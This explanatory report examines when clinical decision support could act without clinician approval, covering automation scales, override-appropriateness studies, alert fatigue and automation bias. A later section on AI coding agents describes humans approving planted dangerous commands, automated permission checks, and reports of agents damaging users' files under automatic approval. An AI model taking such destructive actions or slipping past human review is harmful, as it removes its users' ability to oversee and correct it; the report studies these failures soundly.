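# Reliability thresholds for moving AI from advice to autonomous action

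## What changes when a medical AI stops advising and starts acting?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts or recommendations at the time of a decision but leaves the decision to the clinician. The first such programs date from the 1970s, when most were academic projects. By 2017 about 40% of US hospitals had an advanced version. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes traditional systems as comparing a patient's record with a store of medical knowledge, then showing the clinician an assessment or a recommendation. Many systems store this knowledge as IF-THEN rules drawn from the medical literature or from practice, while others use machine learning to find patterns in past data.

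An advisory medical AI has no effect unless a person acts on its output, whereas an autonomous system's decisions take effect without a person approving each case first. A doctor can recognize and discard bad advice, but a bad decision that the software carries out itself affects the patient directly. A level of accuracy that is adequate for an adviser may therefore be far too low for a system that acts. The practical problem is deciding how much better the system must be and what evidence would show that it is.

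Until recently this problem was mostly hypothetical. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. They found that the healthcare products marketed as "agents" worked under near-total human oversight, and that the interviewees disagreed on what "agentic" meant. In 2026, however, Utah was running pilots meant to let AI systems prescribe certain drugs without a clinician approving each prescription.

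### One alert, step by step

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, comes in with a urinary tract infection, and the doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The antibiotic inhibits an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and it may also reduce the vitamin K that gut bacteria make. Both effects would strengthen the warfarin, which can cause bleeding. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* cites a study of warfarin users aged 65 or older in which those who took this antibiotic had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital stay for bleeding. In another study of warfarin users, the rate of such stays was about five times as high with the antibiotic.

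Hospitals differ in how their record systems respond when a doctor orders drugs that interact. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The record system there used about 5,000 interaction rules to check each new order against the patient's active medications. If a pair of drugs was life-threatening, the system issued a hard stop, an alert that blocked the order until the doctor discontinued one of the drugs. If a pair was likely to cause serious injury, as with warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the doctor had to cancel the order or choose a reason for going ahead, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". Less serious pairs produced only a notice that did not interrupt the doctor's work.

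A clinician who sees an alert and proceeds anyway has overridden it. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the doctor may know that the patient cannot take the alternative antibiotics and may plan to test the patient's clotting within days. An override is appropriate if expert reviewers later judge it clinically correct.

Clinicians get too many alerts. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that the vast majority of alerts from drug-ordering systems are clinically inconsequential, and that clinicians who get used to ignoring them also ignore the few that warn of serious harm. Alert fatigue is this declining response to alerts that come too often or matter too little.

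### From suggesting to acting alone

A hard stop already gives software some power over an order, so the line between advice and action is less sharp than it looks. Engineers mapped the ground in between decades ago. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, and the FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, contains a version of it. The scale runs from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without any human involvement. Five of the steps matter most for medicine. Here they are for a program that has judged the antibiotic order dangerous:

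| Step | What the software does | How a clinician can stop a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Recommends cancelling the order | By ignoring the recommendation |
| Act after approval | Prepares the cancellation and waits for a click | By withholding the click |
| Act unless vetoed | Gives notice that it will cancel in, say, ten minutes | By objecting in time |
| Act and report | Cancels the order, then notifies the doctor | By reversing the cancellation, perhaps after missed doses |
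| Act alone | Cancels the order and notifies nobody | Only by finding out some other way |

The biggest change comes when the software moves from acting only after a clinician approves to acting unless a clinician vetoes. A doctor who is too busy to look at the screen then lets the decision through instead of holding it up. Acting unless vetoed therefore already counts as autonomous action, even though a clinician is nominally still involved.

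A single ladder of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four kinds of work that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the warfarin case, the software already does all the acquiring and analyzing (no doctor runs through 5,000 rules by hand), and the dispute is only about choosing the action and carrying it out. Similarly, a program that reads a scan unaided but leaves the treatment to a doctor automates a great deal of analysis but no action.

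Medicine now has its own version of the ladder. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, a set of codes that US clinicians use to report their services for payment. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the responsible panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without interpreting them, augmentative software computes something new such as a risk score, and autonomous software draws its own clinical conclusions. The autonomous class has three levels:

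- **Level I** software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must implement or reject it.
- **Level II** software must give the clinician a reasonable opportunity to negate an action before it happens.
- **Level III** software starts managing the patient by itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

Level I software on the AMA's scale has no effect until a clinician accepts its recommendation, so it is advisory despite the word "autonomous" in its label. Level III software still requires clinicians to review its performance, typically over many interventions, so the scale has no category for a system that nobody oversees. Insurers can use the classification to match payment to what the software does. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI code in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43.

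Under the FAA standard, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk. Applied literally, this rule would keep a large part of prescribing at the lowest step of the table. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for how much risk is too much. It also rests on the assumption that the human check makes the decision safer, which should be measured.

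### A thousand drug orders

A tool that checks drug orders can miss a dangerous order or flag a safe one. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of safe orders that it leaves alone. A clinician looking at an alert cares instead about the positive predictive value, the share of the tool's alerts that are correct.

Suppose that doctors write 1,000 drug orders, that 10 of them are dangerous, and that a tool checks them all with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 10 dangerous orders, it flags 9 and misses 1. Of the 990 safe orders, it passes 891 and flags 99. The doctors see 108 alerts, and 9 of these are right, so the positive predictive value is 9/108, or about 8%. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of orders that are dangerous:

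positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The figure is low because dangerous orders are rare. Raising the sensitivity hardly helps, because a tool that caught all 10 would still be right in only 10 of 109 alerts, or about 9%. The specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half of the alerts to be right at 90% sensitivity. The FAA standard likewise states that when an event is improbable, even a very sensitive warning system will produce mostly false alarms.

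These invented numbers are close to real ones. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 92,272 drug orders at a tertiary hospital produced 7,098 interaction alerts, or 77 per 1,000 orders, and that physicians overrode about 92% of the alerts. In the example, a doctor with perfect judgment would also override about 92% of the alerts (99 of 108). So the override rate alone cannot show whether doctors are weighing every alert correctly or dismissing nearly all of them without thought.

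When the tool only advises, doctors have to dismiss 99 false alerts. Each dismissal takes a few seconds and adds a little to alert fatigue, which is a real but tolerable burden if doctors heed the 9 correct alerts. If the same tool, with the same accuracy, could cancel whatever it flags, it would stop all 9 dangerous orders but also cancel 99 treatments that the patients should have had.

A missed case is a real problem, such as a dangerous order, that the tool does not flag, whatever the person then does. When the tool only advises, a missed case may not hurt anyone, because the doctor may reconsider or a pharmacist may spot the dangerous combination. It becomes an error of omission only when a person also fails to act on the problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the tool misses one dangerous order in every 1,000 orders, and clinicians notice half of the missed cases. Then one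 dangerous order in every 2,000 orders gets past both the tool and the clinicians. If the tool decides alone and nobody checks, the figure rises to one in 1,000, so the harm from misses doubles even though the tool's sensitivity is still 90%.

A false alert from an advisory tool does harm only when a person acts on it, which is an error of commission. If the tool has the authority to cancel treatments, every false alert cancels one.

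The value of this second chance depends on how alert people stay while using a tool. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or the absence of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants whose tool wrongly gave no alert missed more prescribing errors than participants who had no tool. So the 50% in the example isn't fixed, and a figure from doctors working unaided would probably overstate what they catch when using software.

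### What a case for autonomy must establish

Anyone who proposes to remove the clinician has to show how often the system errs, and even an error-free record can be weak evidence of a low error rate. Sutton and colleagues describe an algorithm at a hospital in Heidelberg that switched patients to drugs on the hospital's own list. It could handle 91.6% of 202 consultations automatically, with no errors. That is about 185 correct decisions, but a system that errs once in every 200 decisions on average would have roughly a 40% chance of producing the same record.

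Developers can easily measure how often the AI and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision (concordance), but the two can agree and both be wrong. Many systems also escalate some cases to a clinician instead of deciding them. For these systems, the relevant error rate is the one among the cases they decide themselves.

The error rate means little unless we know how much the human check was contributing. If the cancelling tool replaces a doctor who judges every alert correctly, it prevents no additional harm and adds 99 wrong cancellations across the 1,000 orders. If it replaces a doctor who ignores every alert and notices nothing unaided, it stops 9 dangerous orders that would otherwise have reached patients. Real clinicians fall somewhere in between, and where they fall has to be measured. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) point out in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI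 teaming in healthcare* that hospitals keep a human in every decision as a safeguard against AI errors, yet there is little evidence that using AI tools this way improves overall performance.

The severity of the errors also matters. Even compared with the doctor who ignores everything, the tool wrongly cancels 99 treatments to stop 9 dangerous orders. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous order does, on average, more than 11 times as much harm as a wrongly cancelled treatment (99 divided by 9). This is plausible when the danger is a fatal bleed and the cancelled drug is an acne cream, but much less so when the cancelled drug is an antibiotic for pneumonia. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about biopsies of the large bowel, where an abnormal finding can be anything from a minor change that needs no treatment to cancer. A single accuracy figure treats all of these alike. A reliability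 threshold is the highest error rate, weighted by severity, at which removing case-by-case review is justified, so it will be different for an acne cream and for warfarin.

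## What do ignored alerts show about how reliable computer advice is?

When a clinician overrides an alert about an order, expert reviewers can later use the patient's record to decide whether the clinician or the software was right. Studies of overrides are therefore a bit like a trial run of autonomy. They show how often, for real patients, the software would have done the wrong thing if it could have enforced its alerts, and how often clinicians dismissed alerts they should have followed.

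### How reviewers judge an override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of alerts that appear while clinicians order drugs. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. In the 15 studies that reported appropriateness, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

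The reviewers are usually pharmacists, sometimes physicians or nurses. A group of clinicians first writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier publications and their own experience. The reviewers then read the patient's chart and check the doctor's reason for dismissing the alert against the criteria. For example, if the reason was that the patient had "already tolerated" the drug, they check whether the patient had taken it before.

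Two reviewers who judge the same overrides nearly always agree. Most studies that measured this used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of overrides appropriate. If they chose which ones at random, they would still agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 95%, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.95 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.84. Poly and colleagues report kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

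Agreement between reviewers means that trained people apply the same criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be wrong. Both reviewers also work from the same chart, and the doctor may have known something about the patient that nobody wrote down. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for an override, but they may not have done it. Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirmed that physicians had monitored their patients.

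The results also depend on which overrides researchers review. For interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranges from 0% to 84% across the studies. The 0% comes from an intensive care study that reviewed only 15 interaction overrides, for all of which clinicians had given the reason "inaccurate warning", so it is very weak evidence about interaction alerts in general. Slight and colleagues had a much larger sample from primary care practices, where clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant ones. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68.2%) appropriate, but the sample came entirely from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may not be typical. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 34 put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can kill.

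How often an override is appropriate also depends on what the alert is about. One of the 23 studies in the review, a three-year study of inpatients at a teaching hospital, found that overrides were appropriate for 98% of duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% of allergy alerts, 62% of drug-interaction alerts, and only 2.2% of alerts that suggested a substitute because of the patient's kidney function. Many allergy alerts fire because the new drug is related to one that the patient once reacted to, and often the patient has taken it since without trouble.

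### If the software had enforced its alerts

If a clinician appropriately overrode an alert, carrying out its advice automatically would have been wrong. If the override was inappropriate, automatic execution would have helped, and if the clinician accepted the alert, it would have changed nothing.

One intensive care study in the review shows the combined effect of these cases, because the researchers also tracked what happened to the patients. They counted adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medication, including those the drug had only possibly caused. All columns except the middle one come from Poly and colleagues. The middle column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were appropriate, which gives the share of all alerts that the software would have been wrong to enforce.

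| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrong to enforce (at least) | Adverse events per 100 appropriate overrides | Adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 70% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 75% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 42% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drugs risky in old age | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
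| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 85% | 0 | 30.8 |

The multiplication assumes that the overrides the reviewers examined resemble the rest. This is a bit doubtful, because the researchers picked certain kinds of alert in advance, and the row on old age is based on only 21 overrides. The results are also minimums, because nobody reviewed the alerts that clinicians accepted, and some of those may have been wrong too.

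The interaction alerts were far too unreliable for software to act on without a clinician. Out of every 100, clinicians accepted about 8, appropriately overrode about 75 and inappropriately overrode about 17. Software that cancelled every flagged order would have corrected 17 mistakes and made 75 new ones. At the rates in the table, about 2 of the 17 inappropriate overrides would have led to an adverse event, as would 1 or 2 of the 75 appropriate ones, so cancelling every order could have prevented three or four adverse events at most. To justify 75 wrong cancellations, the average adverse event would have to do more than 20 times as much harm as the average wrong cancellation.

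The alerts were still worth reading. Across all alert types, adverse events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Patients with an inappropriate override also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer. This was an observational study, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, and clinicians probably dismissed some alerts about patients in real danger.

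A doctor can also be right to override an accurate alert. The warfarin interaction is real even when the doctor is right to go ahead with the order, and software that cancelled the order because of it would be making a mistake. A record of accurate warnings therefore isn't enough to justify letting the software cancel orders.

### Why the override rate proves so little

Kidney alerts are the clearest example. In the intensive care study, clinicians overrode 97.1% of them and were usually right. About half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined concerned electrolytes such as potassium, where the warnings had little clinical value. EHRIntelligence describes a larger study of inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where clinicians overrode all of the roughly 42,000 kidney-related alerts. The researchers classified 90.5% of the overrides as appropriate, but only 12.5%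 of the alerts that recommended a dose change.

Outpatient doctors overrode kidney alerts less often, but a smaller share of their overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Of 289 overrides checked, only 85 (29.4%) were appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily. Ranking these hospitals and practices by override rate alone would have given the best rating to the prescribers whose overrides were least often appropriate.

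Low override rates can also be misleading. Clinicians in the intensive care study overrode just 2.3% of the alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, but most of those overrides were mistakes. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) reports that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were justified.

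Computer logs can miss overrides because they typically record one only when the doctor leaves the order unchanged. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The researchers therefore counted it as an override if the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. Without this correction, a log would overstate how often the software persuaded doctors, because some had only postponed the order.

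### Overload or learned disregard?

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for inappropriate overrides, but there are two ideas about how it works. One is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort through, so they miss useful ones among the useless. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians learn to disregard an alert they see repeatedly, responding well while it is new and then less and less. A hospital that believes the overload explanation should send fewer useless alerts, while one that believes in desensitization might change how old alerts look so that people notice them again.

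Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013 these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

Each additional reminder clinicians got per visit was associated with a 30% drop in their likelihood of accepting any one reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. This pattern fits overload from complicated visits full of uninformative alerts rather than from long working days.

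To test desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders month by month. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder, showed an early peak followed by a decline, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

The study found no sign that clinicians respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use, but it covered only six reminders, none of them a drug alert. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall. The paper also cites an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians probably do become desensitized to some alerts.

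The finding about repeats also fits a third possibility, that clinicians learn which alerts are irrelevant and sensibly ignore them. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert for a patient once had a 99.9% chance of overriding it again. If the first alert was wrong, the repeat was probably wrong too, and clinicians may have ignored it more because they remembered it than because they were fatigued. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether individual overrides were appropriate, so their data can't distinguish clinicians who had stopped paying attention from those who had already considered the alert and rejected it.

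Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave an explicit criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. This would keep researchers from counting a correct dismissal as a symptom of alert fatigue, but nobody has validated the measure yet.

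Comparing override rates across types of alert is a rough test for fatigue. If fatigue drives overrides, clinicians should override all types at similar rates, because a person who has stopped reading alerts can't tell them apart. The intensive care figures are mixed. Clinicians overrode four types of alert 84% to 97% of the time, which looks like fatigue, but they followed nearly all the alerts about drugs for older patients.

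Asking clinicians doesn't settle the question. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians complained about alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a chart to do something else. Yet some reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. In a survey, these clinicians would count as free of alert fatigue, although they would be unlikely to notice an important alert.

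### What better alerts have achieved

The obvious remedy is to remove irrelevant alerts. In a before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a pediatric hospital did this with its interaction alerts, and the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. They still overrode about six alerts for every one they accepted. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists more ambitious redesigns: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular prescriber is likely to dismiss. So far, researchers have shown each to be feasible only at single sites. Suppressing the alerts a prescriber tends to ignore also seems risky, since it would hide those the prescriber is wrong to override along with those the prescriber is right to override.

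*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and compared systems with and without particular features. Improvements in care were 4.8 percentage points larger with systems that made clinicians give a reason for not following the advice, and 4.4 points larger with systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action from within the system. Designers had considered alert fatigue in only 17 of the trials, where improvements were 1.7 points larger, a difference that could easily be chance.

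These comparisons are between different trials, so a feature may just be a marker of a better-run project. The final statistical model kept only pediatric settings and low initial adherence to the recommended care as predictors of larger gains, so it included neither of the two helpful features.

### How much good advice does when people can ignore it

In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received this care, so the software would raise the share to about 45%. For prescribing alone, the average gain was 4.4 points. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62.

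Patients' health changed much less. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or had a bleed, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

One reason for the modest gains is that clinicians often don't use the tools. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, measured uptake, the number of times clinicians used a system divided by the number of times they could have. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies (12.4%) reported uptake, so in most trials readers can't tell whether the advice failed or nobody looked at it. Uptake was higher where developers had formally checked the patient data the system relied on, and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended care,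 such as the cost of a drug.

Letting a tool act without a clinician would fix low uptake, but it wouldn't fix advice that is wrong or makes little difference. If clinicians use a tool about a third of the time and care improves by 5.8 points, applying its advice every time might improve care by about 17 points (5.8 divided by 0.342). I think this estimate is much too high, even ignoring that the two figures come from different sets of trials. Clinicians presumably use a tool more when they expect it to help, so the advice they don't use would bring less benefit per case and be wrong more often. The estimate also counts any recommendation that is followed as good care, although the measured effect on patients' health was close to zero.

 

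### Do people check AI agents more carefully?

Programmers now make a similar choice many times a day. AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission before an action that could do damage. Approving such a request is much like overriding an alert, because in both cases the easiest option is to click the button that lets the work continue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% has the same weakness as a hospital's override rate.

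Anthropic got around this by planting an error in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

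Anthropic published these numbers to support making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The 89% is the share of dangerous commands that auto mode caught, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for how many safe commands it would block. Still, the human testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so even a large correction would leave most of them approved.

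The decline within a session looks like the desensitization that Ancker and colleagues did not find. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they were repeated. The results may differ because Anthropic measured dozens of prompts in one sitting, while Ancker and colleagues compared monthly averages. Those averages would hide a daily pattern in which a clinician reads alerts carefully in the morning but clicks through them by noon.

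There is also some evidence of a slower drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Among those who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. Approvals of a fourth agent, Cursor, fell by 10.3 points, but that figure comes from only 10 reviewers. The similar rises across three products suggest that the reviewers changed, though the agents may also have improved.

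Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Their accounts point to fatigue, so repeated approval need not mean growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

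Experienced users seem to largely stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work as it happens. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This can work well for code, where a user can often undo a bad change, but it suits prescribing less well because a patient can't undo taking a drug.

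## What errors follow when clinicians rely on a tool that is wrong or silent?

Cases where clinicians go along with software that is wrong are harder to study than overrides, because hospital logs don't record errors that nobody notices. Researchers therefore plant errors in simulations. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues in Australia, is the simulation closest to the drug alerts discussed so far.

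The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. For each of nine fictional patients, each student read a short history and then prescribed a list of drugs on a simulated ordering system. Only one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

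Every student did three scenarios with no decision support, three with correct support and three with faulty support. Correct support flagged only the dangerous drug, while faulty support missed it and flagged a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check against a drug handbook built into the system.

| Decision support | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug | Scenarios in which students left out the safe comparison drug |
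|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues report that students missed 77.8% of prescribing errors when the software failed to alert them, compared with 49.1% when they had no software. They describe this as 28.7% more errors, which is the difference in percentage points; the relative increase is about 58%. False alerts had a larger effect, raising the share of scenarios in which students withheld a safe drug by 56.9 percentage points.

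Correct support cut total prescribing errors, including slips such as copying a dose wrongly, by 58.8%, and faulty support raised them by 86.6%. The 86.6% is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded some scenarios, leaving 320 errors in 324 scenarios without support and 597 errors in 356 scenarios with faulty support. The increase per scenario was about 70%.

The lists had either three or eight drugs, and in some scenarios the system interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither the longer lists nor the interruptions made students rely on the software more. But students without support missed the dangerous drug about as often on short lists (45.8%) as on long ones (48.3%), so the long lists may not have been much harder.

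The missing alert may not account for the whole 28.7-point increase, because the faulty software always showed a false alert in the same scenario. A student who saw the false alert may have taken it for the problem with that list and stopped looking.

Even so, these results change the earlier example of a tool that misses one dangerous order in every 1,000. That example assumed clinicians notice half of the missed cases, about what these students managed without software. When the software failed to warn them, they noticed only 22%. At that rate, a dangerous order would get past both the tool and the clinician about once in 1,300 orders, instead of once in 2,000.

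The tool could still help students miss fewer dangerous orders overall. They missed 8.3% of those it flagged and 77.8% of those it didn't, compared with 49.1% without support. At these rates, students would miss fewer with the tool than without it if it flagged more than about 41% of dangerous orders. This calculation leaves out the harm from false alerts, which would be substantial if students withheld a safe drug after two-thirds of them.

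### Errors of omission and commission

The distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

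Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map, on the same screen, were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

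Unlike the prescribing software, this aid was usually silent and wrong at different times. The missed events are therefore better evidence that a missing alert does harm by itself. Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both kinds of error through attention. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and they tend to give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling. If the machine then misses a problem, nobody is watching the raw information. If it gives a wrong instruction, the person may act without checking, or may check without taking in what is on the screen.

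There are signs of this inattentive checking in the prescribing experiment. The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information. With faulty support it appeared for 116 of the 120 students, so nearly all of them had opened that information at some point. Yet 92 of the 116 missed the dangerous drug, and 69 withheld the safe one. Some probably looked up the wrong drug, while others may have read the right entry and still trusted the alert. A record that a clinician opened the reference is therefore poor evidence that they checked the decision.

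### Why a missing alert is harder to check than a wrong one

A doctor who doubts an alert only has to check the drug and the reason it gives. Without an alert, the doctor has to look for a problem that could be anywhere. The long lists in the prescribing experiment combined eight drugs with nine other facts about the patient, such as allergies and test results. That makes 100 pairs that include at least one drug, any of which could be dangerous. The short lists had only 12 such pairs. Students did no worse on the long lists, which suggests that they weren't searching either kind of list systematically.

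Searching the orders that the tool didn't flag also rarely finds an error. In the example of 1,000 orders, the tool raises no alert on 892, and only one of these is dangerous. Checking them all at a minute each would take a doctor almost 15 hours. Checking all 108 alerts would take less than two hours and find nine dangerous orders. A busy doctor who skips the unflagged orders is being sensible, but will miss the dangerous one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people more generally defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

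Hospitals can make doctors respond to an alert, for instance by requiring a reason for an override, but they have no comparable method when the tool fails to raise one. An unflagged order also leaves no record of whether anyone thought about it, so hospitals can't count errors of omission the way they count overrides.

The same asymmetry appeared in a follow-up experiment in Skitka's report, which tested ways to reduce these errors among 144 students working alone or in pairs. Those who learned about errors of omission and commission beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. But the lesson didn't help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction reduced either kind of error. The prompt could hardly have prevented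 errors of omission, since it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

### Wrong advice from newer AI

A drug alert is usually a sentence or two, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give reasons for its answer and cite sources. This could make a mistake easier to spot or more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage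 points after adjustment.

The average understates the harm on the flawed cases, because both groups received sound recommendations on three of the six cases. If the errors had no effect on those three, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

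*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how physicians responded to errors that a model made on its own. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered questions unaided, then saw the AI's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%).

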